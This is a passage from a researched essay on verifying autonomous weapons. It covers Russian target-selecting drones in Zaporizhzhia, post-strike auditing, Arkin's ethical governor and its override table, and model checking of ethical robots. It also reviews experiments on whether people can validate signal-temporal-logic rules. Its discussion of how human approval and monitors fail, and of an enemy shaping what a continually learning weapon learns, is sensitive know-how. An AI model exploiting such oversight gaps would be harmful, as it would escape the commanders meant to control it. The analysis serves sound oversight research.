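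The timing supports them. By 1 July Beskrestnov had described a Molniya with a camera, a computer and no control antenna, according to UNIAN's *Плохой знак*. Two days later he reported that Russia was using the autonomous version in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia, according to Levytska (2026), *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*. So he had identified this type of drone in the city before the three deaths. For the V2U, another Russian model, the evidence also includes behaviour. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the drone's onboard computing and missing communication parts, along with observations of V2Us selecting targets and flying in coordinated groups.

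Together, this evidence makes it likely that Russia was sending target-selecting drones at Zaporizhzhia and that one of them killed the three civilians. It doesn't establish what the software was doing in the last seconds of that flight, and there is no Russian account to compare it with. Life.ru, an outlet with Russian state funding, had welcomed the antenna-less drones on 1 July in *Без связи и контроля извне* (2026), but the article relied on Beskrestnov's statement and so adds no independent confirmation. Meduza's summary of the strike report includes no Russian confirmation or denial.

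A non-expert with an intact wreck could see that it has no antenna and photograph the computer for others to identify. If the wreck is badly broken, they can't be sure the drone had no antenna, because the blast may have torn it off. Finding out what the computer did takes specialists, and encryption could have stopped them too. Opening the drone is also dangerous. Beskrestnov described an intercepted Molniya with a separate detonation circuit that triggers when someone lifts the top cover. The best-preserved drones are those that failed to explode, so they may not be typical of those that worked.

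### What the explosion removes

To audit a flight, a reviewer needs a surviving record, reliable time and position data, and knowledge of what the weapon hit. Without the record, nobody can check whether the drone crossed a forbidden zone or what its software had stored about the object it was attacking.

The reviewer can recover some of the missing time and position data from evidence on the ground. A damaged wall shows where the flight ended more reliably than the drone's own position estimate would. The Molniya navigated by matching terrain images, so a bad match would have put the same error into any log. Security footage or the record of an emergency call can give the time of impact, if the timestamp is accurate.

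Finding out what the weapon hit requires access to the site, and a full audit also requires the crew's orders. Ukrainian investigators could walk around the site in Zaporizhzhia but didn't have the orders, and the Russian crew who had them couldn't get to the site. In a war, the two sides are unlikely to combine what they know.

Even a complete survey of the damage shows only what the drone hit, which may differ from what it was attacking. Suppose a drone limited to attacking propane tanks hits a building. The software may have correctly picked a tank and then flown too low to clear the building, mistaken part of the building for a tank, or not yet picked a target. A log could distinguish between these cases, but the damage would look the same in all three. Knowing the code doesn't fully solve this, because the software's choice of target also depends on the camera images, which vary. People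 in Zaporizhzhia, for example, now prop plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

A log would also not fix a limit that permits the wrong targets. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these trial drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. A drone that obeyed this limit perfectly would still have attacked a petrol station, so it would pass verification even though the limit would fail validation.

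### Launch records and preset limits

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that when drones fly jammed missions behind enemy lines, no one can verify what they saw or targeted, even afterwards, and that only what people entered before launch then remains relevant to liability. This seems right about what the drone saw but is too strong about the rest, since investigators in Zaporizhzhia established where the drone struck and say they learned what it was looking for. But people must make the launch record before the drone leaves, and that record survives the explosion if they keep a copy elsewhere.

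The record for this type of weapon can contain little detail. In Gwara Media (2026), Beskrestnov says that such drones don't need a concrete target, and that one could be told, for example, to fly in a certain direction until it sees the first warehouse. From the record, a non-expert could check who approved that instruction and whether anyone had found out what the warehouses in that direction contained, but not which warehouse the drone attacked. Someone outside the crew should also have the record before take-off, because otherwise the crew could rewrite the order after a bad result.

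A preset area has a similar weakness, because the launch file can show that somebody entered the right boundary but not that the drone stayed inside it. Battery life is a cruder limit that doesn't depend on the targeting software. If tests show that a drone cannot fly for more than 30 minutes, an operator can conclude that it is no longer flying an hour after launch. It may still be dangerous, though, because a drone that came down without exploding still has its explosive charge.

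The time and place of launch and impact also put a limit on the route. Let *a* be the distance from the launch point to some place on the map, and *b* the distance from that place to the impact. A drone that passed over the place flew at least *a* + *b*. If its highest possible speed over the ground is *v* and the flight lasted a time *t*, it cannot have been there when

*a* + *b* > *v* × *t*.

In an invented example, a drone hits a point 24 kilometres from its launch site after 20 minutes, and cannot exceed 90 kilometres per hour. It flew at most 30 kilometres. One hospital lies 10 kilometres to the side of the midpoint of the straight line between launch and impact. A detour over it would take

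2 × √(12² + 10²) ≈ 31.2 kilometres,

so the drone did not fly over that hospital. For a hospital 8 kilometres to the side, the detour is about 28.8 kilometres, and the reviewer cannot rule it out. A non-expert can do this with a map and a ruler, after an engineer has supplied a maximum speed that allows for a tailwind. The result is much weaker than a log, because it leaves open a region up to 18 kilometres wide.

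### Telemetry and a second drone

Telemetry is the data a drone transmits during flight. While the link lasts, the operator receives a partial log that the explosion can't destroy. After the last message, the area where the drone could be keeps growing. At 90 kilometres per hour, after four minutes it may be anywhere within 6 kilometres of where it sent that message. The operator can therefore learn something about the flight up to that message but little about the attack, which may come well after jamming has cut the link.

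Video can show what a drone is targeting as well as where it is. Kohanets, in *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss*, reports that Beskrestnov recognised automatic target lock-on in intercepted footage from Russian drones. An operator who saw the same footage could notice that the software had locked on to an ambulance, even without knowing how it recognises vehicles. But the enemy can intercept video, as the Ukrainians did here, and transmissions also help defenders detect a drone. An army therefore has a strong military reason to build a drone that sends nothing, which leaves the army without telemetry to audit.

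A second drone can film the attack, providing a record that doesn't depend on the weapon's own clock or navigation. From this footage a non-expert could identify what the weapon hit, compare the place with the permitted area, and perhaps see whether a soldier had raised his hands before the explosion. Footage from a later inspection, as near Bakhmut, shows only what was there when the camera arrived. To deliver its footage of the attack, the second drone must either return or keep a link through the jamming. Its pilot also can't stop an attacking drone that has no receiver, even if the pilot sees a civilian car drive into the area.

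## Formal proof of a weapon's decision rules

A drone that transmits nothing and explodes on impact gives its operator little to check after launch, so the checks before launch matter more. The Dutch researchers didn't look inside the software because operators can't read it. Specialists can instead inspect the software and report their finding to the operator. This is easiest when the software follows explicit rules that people wrote.

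### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his team designed rules of this kind for armed robots in the late 2000s. Their system, the ethical governor, sits between the part of the robot that proposes an action and the part that carries it out. It is named after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine within safe bounds.

Whenever the robot proposes to use lethal force, the governor tests the proposal:

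1. The software turns sensor and map data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted area" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". It also checks that the identification of the target is certain enough.
2. It evaluates every prohibition, most of which come from the laws of war. If one applies, the robot may not attack.
3. It looks for an obligation to attack, which must come from the orders for this mission. If it finds none, the robot does not fire, even if nothing forbids it.
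4. It searches through the available weapons and release points for the combination that would do the least harm to civilians. If the harm is still too high for the importance of the target, the robot does not fire.

The third step is stricter than the law requires. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009) that permission alone is inadequate, and that an explicit obligation helps establish who is responsible for an attack.

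The team tested the governor in a simulation, with an uncrewed aircraft whose controller they had set to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. They were inside the permitted area, but the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack. In another, a convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, though the people in the taxi might still have died.

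These scenarios show that a program can apply such rules once it has the right statements about the world. The team assumed accurate identification of targets, so the scenarios didn't test whether a real camera and map would supply those statements. The limits on civilian harm were also hypothetical values in a table. For example, a target with an importance of 2 out of 5 justified "low" collateral damage but not "medium". Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a survey of the field, concludes that no known governor could make the inference needed to judge proportionality. The table avoids that judgement, as the Glass Box would, because people decide beforehand what is acceptable and the program looks it up.

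### What the operator reads, and what the override does

Before a mission, a second program called the responsibility advisor shows the operator each obligation in plain text. The operator ticks them off one by one, reviews any prohibitions that have changed since training, and types their name to accept responsibility.

The operator reads text, but the governor runs a logical formula that somebody else wrote, and the two may not match. In the prototype, the text of the landmark rule forbids attacks on cultural property, while the formula blocks attacks on any identified target near a landmark. The text doesn't give a distance, so an operator who accepted it would not know whether the robot could fire at someone 50 metres from a mosque. Showing the operator the formula would help only if people can read such formulas, which other researchers have tested. In a more basic test by Arkin and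 colleagues, one of the experimenters played a naive user, and the advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. They left it to further experiments to test whether advice of this kind makes users follow the laws of war more closely.

The operator can also override the governor, which sets a "permission to fire" to true or false. The override reverses that setting:

| Governor's setting | Override | Result |
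|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | Weapon cannot fire |
| Do not fire | On | Weapon can fire |
| Fire | Off | Weapon can fire |
| Fire | On | Weapon cannot fire |

One operator can stop an attack immediately. Arkin compared this to "a big red button" in an interview with Communications of the ACM. Making the weapon fire against the governor's rules takes two people, ideally the operator and a superior. The system first shows them an explanation of each rule they are about to break, and it notifies higher authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest it may be wiser to leave out this second override, so that the system can err only on the side of not firing.

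The table can let the weapon fire after an operator has tried to stop it. Suppose an operator presses the button to stop an attack that the governor permits. A moment later the target drives up to a hospital, and the governor switches to "do not fire". If the override is still on, the second row applies and the weapon can fire. The two-person rule would prevent this if the software applied it again at that moment, but the table alone does not guarantee that. A stop button that always blocked the weapon would be safer. A person reviewing the design could easily miss a sequence like this, and engineers use model checking to find such sequences automatically.

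### Model checking on a small agent

Formal verification means proving that a system satisfies a formal specification, a requirement written in a mathematical language. In model checking, a computer does this by examining every possible sequence of events in a model of the system.

Take an invented agent, meaning a program that chooses its own actions, in control of one weapon. Its state consists of two facts: whether the camera has confirmed a target, and whether the weapon is locked, ready or fired. There are 2 × 3 = 6 possible states. An engineer would check the agent as follows:

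1. **List the states and the moves between them.** At the start there is no target and the weapon is locked. The camera can confirm a target, and can lose it again. If a target is confirmed, the agent makes the weapon ready. If the weapon is ready, the agent fires, which ends the run.
2. **State the property.** The weapon must never fire without a confirmed target.
3. **Search every reachable state.** The computer follows every possible move from the start, then every move from each new state, until it finds no more new states.
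4. **Return a counterexample.** If the search reaches a forbidden state, the computer prints the path that led there. Here, the camera confirms a target, the agent makes the weapon ready, the camera loses the target, and the agent fires.

The firing rule is wrong because it checks only whether the weapon is ready. The engineer can change the agent so that losing the target locks the weapon again, and then repeat the search. The computer now reaches only four of the six states, none of them forbidden. This proves that the model cannot reach a forbidden state, whereas a hundred successful test runs might never have included a target that disappeared at the wrong moment.

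The proof may still not hold for the actual weapon, because the corrected model treats losing the target and locking the weapon as a single step. If the real lock takes a fifth of a second to close, the weapon could fire during that time, in a state the model doesn't contain.

A larger system also has far more states to search. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so an agent with thirty such facts has more than a billion. Engineers therefore simplify the model they check, and each simplification may leave out something that matters.

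### A robot, a hole and two people

Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, computer scientists then at the University of Liverpool, have applied model checking to programs that choose between harmful outcomes. Their 2015 paper with Winfield, *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, studies a robot that predicts the consequences of each possible move, discards the moves that would do more harm than others, and picks the remaining move that brings it closest to its goal.

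Their world was a 5-by-5 grid with a hole in the centre. Two people stood on one side, and at each step each had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The robot could move to any square and save a person by getting in the way.

The researchers proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that nobody ever fell into the hole, because in some situations the hole lay between the robot and the second person, and the robot would have fallen in before reaching them. They then proved a narrower property for each of the two people. If the robot believed that the person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, it would never come to believe that the person had fallen in.

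Here, the robot "believes" a statement if that statement is stored in its data, so the property concerns the robot's record of events. In this small simulation, the record was accurate.

The narrower proof also depended on how the program chose between equally good squares. When both people were in danger at once, the robot never abandoned somebody it could have reached, because its first move always took it to the same far corner, and from there the hole blocked its path to the second person. Dennis and colleagues note that the outcome would have been different if the robot had chosen between equally good squares at random. An update that changed only how the program breaks ties could therefore invalidate the proof, even though a programmer might think the change harmless.

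In earlier experiments, Winfield's team used small wheeled robots to play all the parts. The rescuer diverted a single "person" every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%, partly because of noise and differences in who moved first. These physical tests include some real-world unpredictability but cover only the runs the team tried, whereas the proof covers every possible course of events, though only on a grid of 25 squares.

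### What such a proof takes for granted

Dennis, Fisher and others applied the same technique to uncrewed aircraft in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016). Their program, Ethan, receives flight plans from a separate planner. Each plan comes with a list of the collisions it would cause and the rules of the air it would break, and Ethan ranks the plans by the principles they violate. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the researchers verified that Ethan only chose a plan that violated a principle if every other available plan was worse.

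This guarantee resembles what a commander would want from a weapon. But Ethan relies on the planner's lists, and the planner may use methods that are hard to verify. If the planner overlooks a collision, Ethan can select the fatal plan and still satisfy the proof. Fisher (2015) described this limit in a talk on the work: "we verify not what system does, but what it tries to do".

Even when a weapon's decision rules have been formally proved, the operator has to trust its perception. If the recognition software misses 2 in every 100 protected buildings, a rule against firing near them will not protect those 2.

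The rules may also be wrong for the surroundings. Nallur objects that the aircraft proof assumes a single context that the designers foresaw, which makes it unsuitable for an unconstrained environment. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues partly answer this in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* by giving a program different values for different contexts. In their example, a smart home gains 1 point for switching off a light. It loses 10 points for leaving people unable to see in the evening, but none for doing so at night. It therefore leaves the light on in the evening, when switching it off would total −9, and switches it off at night, when the total is +1. Model checking can then show that the program respects the residents' most important values in every specified context.

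A weapon could have separate rules for farmland and towns in the same way. But the smart home gets the facts about its context from outside the verified program. If a weapon mistook a village for farmland, it would apply the farmland rules there even though its verified program worked correctly.

A proof, like a test result, applies to one version, including its settings and, if the property depends on it, the map. An operator can't judge which changes are harmless, as the robot's tie-breaking shows. The cautious policy is therefore to treat any changed version as unproved until the specialists have rechecked it.

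### Why learned components are harder

The rules in these examples are explicit, but the drones in Ukraine recognised their targets with software trained on images. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) said that a full formal proof was probably unrealistic for complete, complex systems, partly because some of their components do not work with explicit symbols. It described formal verification as one source of evidence among others.

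The first difficulty is stating the property to be proved. "The weapon never identifies an ambulance as a tank" is clear to a person, but a proof needs a mathematical definition of every image that shows an ambulance, and nobody has one. Specialists can state a weaker property, for example that changing the brightness of each pixel in one photograph by up to 1% does not change the label. A proof of this property would not cover an ambulance seen from another angle.

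Even with a precise property, the calculation can become enormous. A common method works out the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network can have. Take a toy network with one input *x* between 0 and 1. Two units, *a* and *b*, each copy the input, and the output is

*s* = 0.5 + *a* − *b*.

Since *a* and *b* are always equal, *s* is always 0.5. But a method that treats the two units separately has to allow for *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, which gives *s* = −0.5, so it fails to prove that *s* is above zero.

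Dividing the range of *x* into three equal parts solves the problem. Within each part *a* and *b* can differ by at most one third, so *s* is at least 0.5 − 0.33 = 0.17. But dividing the ranges of ten inputs into three parts each gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cases, and a small photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs.

The verification tools of 2025 and 2026 are much better than this toy method because they track how units depend on each other and divide the range only where it helps. They still work best on small networks or on small changes around a given input. Research on explicit decision models also continues. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) proposes checking models of risk-based ethical decisions with Petri nets, the diagrams that Verdiesen used for drone missions, but this doesn't solve the problem of recognising an ambulance.

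Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a limit that does not depend on recognition. A rule that blocks the weapon within 500 metres of listed coordinates needs only the weapon's position and a map, and a separate monitor can enforce it in flight. A rule against attacking people who are surrendering cannot be replaced this way, because the weapon has to recognise surrender.

### A weapon that keeps learning

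Most AI systems learn from a fixed set of data and then stay the same, but those with continual learning keep updating themselves after deployment. In Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, Ayeza Areej, a researcher at the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies in Islamabad, points out that certification applies to specified conditions at a particular time, so it may mean less and less as such a system changes. She does not count the reported autonomous attacks in Ukraine as examples of continual learning, since those drones were not adapting to battlefield data.

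An enemy can also influence what an adaptive weapon learns. Suppose enemy fighters travel in civilian minibuses for two weeks. A weapon that updates itself from combat footage may start treating minibuses as military vehicles and keep doing so after the fighters return to trucks. The specialists who certified the original version would have had no reason to test for this.

Arkin's design limits the problem by allowing changes only to explicit rules, only between missions, and only if the operator is told about them. This works because the operator can read a changed rule. When a neural network learns, millions of its numbers may change slightly, and an accurate list of those changes would be useless to the operator. A ministry could instead freeze the network and certify each new version before use, but the weapon would then adapt more slowly.

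### Should the overseer see inside?

Uri Maoz, a cognitive neuroscientist, argues against relying on human approval at all, because overseers don't understand what the AI system is computing. His essay appeared in MIT Technology Review in April 2026, and the magazine's Italian edition lists it as *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra*. Maoz describes an "intention gap" between what an AI system calculates and what the human overseer understands before an attack. The overseer may approve a recommendation that looks sensible without knowing that it rests on a calculation they would reject. Maoz wants more research on interpretability, the study of how to make the internal workings of AI systems understandable to people. In one branch, mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to break a neural network down into parts whose function a person can describe.

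The essay *measure what the machine does not what it means*, published on the forum LessWrong, supports that research but holds that overseers can be accountable without its results. It argues that a naval officer who authorises a cruise missile has to know how the missile performs, how it fails and what rules govern its use, but not how its guidance algorithm works. On this view, an AI system needs published error rates, measured in conditions like those it will be used in.

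The essay's main example is an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed more than a hundred children. A preliminary US investigation concluded that the strike relied on outdated intelligence about the building. If so, the essay has a good point, because even a perfect explanation of the software's calculation might not have revealed that the data was old, while a simple check of the date might have. But people had approved the target, so the case also supports Maoz's suspicion that approval can be a formality.

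If a weapon passes 300 independent tests without a mistake, its true error rate could still be 1%, because a weapon with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An error rate estimated from tests also applies only to situations like the tested ones.

A more basic problem with interpretability is that a drone operator can't check a description of a neural network's internal parts any more than they can check a proof. Judging whether the description is complete and labels the parts correctly takes technical expertise. A simplified explanation on the screen would be easier to read, but the operator would then have to trust whoever simplified it. Interpretability could improve the experts' judgement, which is a good reason to pursue it, but the operator would still receive that judgement as a certificate.

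### What a non-expert can check about a certificate

*Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, by Fisher, Collins and colleagues, describes certification as a process in which people verify a system against essential requirements set by a regulator. Operators who don't understand the software rely on the resulting certificate instead, so they need to know what it covers.

Suppose a certificate for an invented weapon reads: "Version 4.2 does not fire within 500 metres of any site on its protected list, if its position error is below 30 metres. Valid for daylight use over open country." An operator is preparing a night mission over a town, and the screen shows version 4.2.1. The certificate does not cover this mission, because the version, time of day and terrain all differ.

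The operator can see without reading any code that the certificate doesn't cover this mission, because the version, light and terrain are all different. Version 4.2.1 may only correct a spelling mistake in a menu, but the operator can't know that and should ask the issuer before launch. A version number can also stay the same when a file changes. It is safer to compare a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the whole file that in practice changes whenever the file does. The operator only has to check whether two codes match, but must trust the device that calculates the file's code. A weapon that learns during use would fail this comparison after its first update.

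The operator should also read the wording of the guarantee closely. It protects only sites on the list, so the operator should find out who made the list and when, and check that it includes every place in the town that ought to be on it. Like the circle around the hospital, the guarantee restricts only the weapon's position, so a weapon 600 metres away could still fire at a target next to the hospital entrance. The operator can notice these gaps without knowing how to program, but has to read the guarantee literally.

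It matters who issued the certificate because the operator can't repeat the proof. A manufacturer that certifies its own weapon has a financial interest in a favourable result, and a government test centre may be under pressure to deliver the weapon quickly. A non-expert can find out whether the issuer was independent of the manufacturer, whether it had access to the software, and whether it has ever refused a certificate. These checks can't rule out mistakes by the specialists.

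The position error is the hardest condition to check in this example. False satellite signals could raise it above 30 metres, and the guarantee would then no longer hold, but nothing on the screen would show this.

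## The MIT Lincoln Laboratory experiments: can people check a robot's written rules?

An operator who reads a certificate has to trust that specialists proved the right thing. Some researchers hope to reduce this dependence by writing a robot's rules in a formal language that people can also read. The operator could then validate the rules by reading them and judging whether a robot that follows them will do what the mission needs. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran two experiments, both with funding from the US Department of Defense, to test whether people can do this.

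### One rule in signal temporal logic

Both experiments used signal temporal logic, a language for rules about quantities that change over time, such as speed or distance. Suppose a robot moves around a grid one square at a time. It has to reach a goal within 30 steps without ever coming within one square of an opponent. Let *r* be its distance from the nearest opponent and *g* its distance from the goal, both in squares. The rule is

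G₀₋₃₀(*r* > 1) ∧ F₀₋₃₀(*g* < 1).

In English, term by term:

- *r* > 1 means that the nearest opponent is more than one square away.
- G₀₋₃₀ ("globally") means that the statement in the brackets after it is true at every step from 0 to 30.
- ∧ means "and".
- *g* < 1 means that the robot is on the goal square.
- F₀₋₃₀ ("finally") means that the statement in the brackets after it is true at one or more steps from 0 to 30.

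The two operators are closely related, because "always true" means the same as "not eventually false". *ReasonSTL* (2026) defines G this way. The language also has an "until" operator.

A computer can easily check one track against this formula, but the person validating the rule has the harder job of considering every track it permits. Suppose somebody writes G₀₋₂₀ instead of G₀₋₃₀. A robot could then keep its distance for 20 steps, run into an opponent at step 25 and reach the goal at step 28 without breaking the rule. A reader who pictures a robot walking safely to the goal will probably approve the faulty version.

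### The 2023 experiment

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to judge rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red opponents, who never moved. Most participants were volunteers from the general public, and the researchers also emailed formal methods research groups to find experts. The researchers adjusted participants' ratings of their own knowledge and counted 13 of the 62 as familiar with formal methods.

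Participants first learned the game and the notation, and answered practice questions with feedback. Each then judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. A case showed a starting position and a rule, and had three possible answers:

- the rule is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins;
- the rule is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it;
- the rule is invalid, because a plan can satisfy it and still lose.

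The researchers presented the rules in three ways: as the raw formula, as text, and as a decision tree. The text version replaced the symbols with English and put each statement on its own line, with nested parts indented. A decision tree is a branching diagram that many AI researchers consider easy for people to interpret.

On average, participants judged 13.6 of the 30 cases correctly, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing evenly among the three answers would score 33%. But half of the rules were valid, so calling every rule valid without reading it would score about 50%, which is better than the average participant did.

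Accuracy did not differ significantly between formula, text and tree, although people tended to prefer the text. The complexity of the rule had no significant effect either, but all the rules were short, with between 17 and 49 symbols. Siu described them as "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system" (MIT News, 2023).

Familiarity with formal methods helped only modestly, and scores among the familiar participants varied widely. These participants were also very confident, and just as confident when wrong as when right. The effect of education is less clear, because it was significant in the main statistical analysis but the simple correlation between education and score was not.

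### Approving rules that allow a loss

People were usually right when a rule was valid and usually wrong when it allowed blue to lose. Both differences were large, at 0.82 and 1.12 standard deviations. Siu and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards affirming that a rule is valid. They suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Finding one didn't answer the question, which was whether the robot could lose.

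This may be why translation into English helped so little. For example, an invented rule for capture the flag might read, "At some step from 0 to 30 the robot is at the flag, and at some step from 0 to 30 it is at home." Every word is familiar, but people naturally read the sentence as a sequence, flag first and then home, because that is what a person giving the order would mean. A robot that starts at home satisfies the second half before it moves, so it can obey the rule by walking to the flag and staying there.

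Researchers had seen something similar in people with training. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2023) studied how learners and researchers misunderstand linear temporal logic, a related language about the order of events. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the study's data on whether people could tell if a given sequence of events satisfied a formula. Correct answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in all but one comparison, which involved sequences that did not match the formula.

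Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret formal rules written in temporal logic, and none had tested this on anyone except the authors. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) still makes the claim, saying that network operators can "validate, understand, and act upon" its learned formulas. It supports this with results on how accurate, varied and simple the formulas were.

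### Making people show their work

If people approve rules because they stop at the first winning plan, making them explore more plans might help. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested this with active learning, in which students work with the material instead of only reading it. The game was the one in the formula above, with a goal to reach in 30 steps and stationary opponents to avoid. Each participant judged ten rules as valid or invalid.

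One group only read the rules. The other two had to draw routes for the robot before answering: three that satisfied the rule and won if they wanted to call it valid, or one that satisfied it and lost if they wanted to call it invalid. In one of these two groups, a program rejected any route that broke the rule, while the other group got no such feedback.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
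| Read the rules only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65% ± 15%, better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the three groups did not differ significantly. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent without clearly improving their accuracy. The groups were small, with 51 people in total before exclusions, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. It also lasted only one session, and Hurley and colleagues point out that many of the studies in which active learning worked well lasted a semester or more.

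Part of the problem was that people misunderstood the rules. In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the rule they were supposed to satisfy. But people who understood a rule well enough to follow it could still misjudge it. When a rule was faulty, routes that satisfied it were more common among people who misjudged it. This makes sense given the task, because a person can follow the instructions by drawing three winning routes that satisfy a faulty rule, then approve the rule without noticing that a fourth route also satisfies it but loses.

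One participant described a better method: imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If it couldn't get caught under the rule, the only thing left to check was whether it might fail to reach the goal in time. An operator could check a weapon's rules the same way, by imagining that the weapon is trying to hit the hospital and looking for a way it could do so without breaking any of them. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people whose jobs train them to find such gaps, such as lawyers and compliance officers.

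### Why 65% is not an improvement on 45%

The second experiment differed from the first in too many ways for a direct comparison.

| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | Three | Two |
| Score from even guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Rules per person | 30 | 10 |
| Symbols per rule | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
| Presentation | Formula, text or tree | Formula only |
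| Basic pay, plus bonus per correct answer | $5 + $0.67 | $15 + $2 |

The number of possible answers matters most. A participant who correctly saw that a rule was faulty but chose the wrong one of the two reasons got no credit in 2023, but would have been right in 2024. Hurley and colleagues also excluded eight people who appeared to have given up, based on their answers or how little time they spent, which probably raised the average. The longer formulas would have lowered it. Nobody can separate these effects using the published averages.

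### What an approval is worth

When an operator approves a rule, the commander wants to know how likely the rule is to be valid. This depends on the operator's accuracy and on the base rate, the share of valid rules among those the operator receives.

The 2023 paper reports the size of the approval bias but no separate percentages for valid and faulty rules. In the 2024 experiment, whether a rule was valid had no significant effect on accuracy, so 65% can serve as a rough figure for both kinds. (The true figures may still differ, since a small study can miss a real difference.) If *b* is the base rate, the probability that an approved rule is valid is

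0.65*b* / (0.65*b* + 0.35(1 − *b*)).

Suppose an operator reviews 1,000 rules and half are valid. The operator approves 325 of the 500 valid rules and 175 of the 500 faulty ones. Of the 500 approved rules, 325 are valid, so an approved rule has a 65% chance of being valid.

Now suppose that competent engineers wrote the rules and 900 of the 1,000 are valid. The operator approves 585 valid rules and 35 faulty ones, so the probability that an approved rule is valid is 585 / 620, or about 94%. That figure is high mostly because 90% of the engineers' rules were valid before the review. The operator also rejects 315 valid rules while catching 65 faulty ones, which is about five false alarms for every fault caught.

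A bias towards approval makes the check even weaker. An operator who recognised 70% of valid rules but only 30% of faulty ones would approve 70% of each kind. The commander would learn nothing from an approval, because an approved rule would be no more likely to be valid than a rule nobody had checked.

Adding a second reviewer would help if the two made mistakes independently. If each were right 65% of the time, both would approve a faulty rule about 12% of the time (0.35 × 0.35). But most people seem to misjudge some rules in the same way. Only 32% of participants in the 2024 experiment were right about the hardest rule, so a majority vote would have got it wrong.

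### Judging examples instead of formulas

Siu and colleagues proposed giving people several rules to choose from and showing examples of the behaviour each one allows. A tool called PICK does both. Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, a paper for the 2026 European Conference on Object-Oriented Programming, describe how it works:

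1. A person describes the rule they want in ordinary language.
2. A language model turns the description into several candidate formulas, typically about four.
3. The tool calculates concrete examples on which the candidates disagree, and shows them in pairs.
4. The person accepts or rejects each example, or marks it as unsure. A candidate that conflicts with two of these judgements drops out.
5. The process stops when one candidate with enough support is left, or none.

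For the hospital limit, one candidate formula might forbid a weapon from being within 500 metres at any time, while another forbids this only when it fires. PICK would show the operator a track that passes 300 metres from the hospital without an attack and ask whether this is acceptable, which the operator can answer without seeing either formula.

The researchers tested the tool on people they recruited online, all with programming experience. Two of the studies covered text patterns, which programs use to recognise valid dates, for example, and access-control policies, which determine who may open or change a file. Each study had three groups of 50. One group chose from a list of candidates without seeing examples. The other two judged examples, one with the candidates on screen and one without. The figures are the percentage of people who reached the right result.

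| Task | List only | Examples, candidates visible | Examples, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of *a* and *b* | 22 | 60 | 72 |
| 24-hour times | 62 | 66 | 84 |
| Calendar dates | 26 | 70 | 66 |
| Variable names | 50 | 58 | 58 |
| Accounting documents | 40 | 66 | 70 |
| Student grades | 46 | 68 | 66 |
| Firewalls and servers | 46 | 60 | 64 |

People who judged examples did better than the list-only group in all 14 comparisons, and significantly better in eight. Showing them the candidates as well made no significant difference.

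The calendar task most closely matches the problem of approving faulty rules, because every candidate was wrong. In the list-only group, 32 of the 50 people chose one anyway. About two thirds of the people who judged examples rejected every candidate.

In the access-control tasks, where a correct candidate existed, people who judged examples were two to four times as likely as the others to reject every candidate. For an offensive weapon, this is usually a better mistake than accepting a wrong rule. If no rule is left, somebody has to go back and clarify the order, whereas a slightly wrong rule might go unnoticed until the weapon acts on it.

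In the remaining study, 50 people with no assumed knowledge of linear temporal logic judged whether sequences of coloured lights were acceptable under a rule. One of the three rules was that whenever the red light is on, the blue light is on then or later. Their judgements led to the right formula 56% of the time. In two earlier studies, people trained in the logic had been right 43% and 44% of the time on the same problems. The novices had a clear advantage on only one problem, and the trained participants had to write a formula themselves, which is generally harder than recognising an acceptable example. It's still impressive that untrained people with a tool could match trained people without one. But the novices still got the wrong formula 44% of the time, and the study didn't include signal temporal logic, where a rule's exact times and distances can also be wrong.

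Judging examples can also miss a mistake that all the candidates share. Suppose every candidate has the hospital at its old address. The tool looks for tracks that some candidates allow and others forbid, but they all allow a flight over the new building, so that track may never appear. PICK lets people supply their own examples, so an operator who knows the town could add the track, but they would have to think of it.

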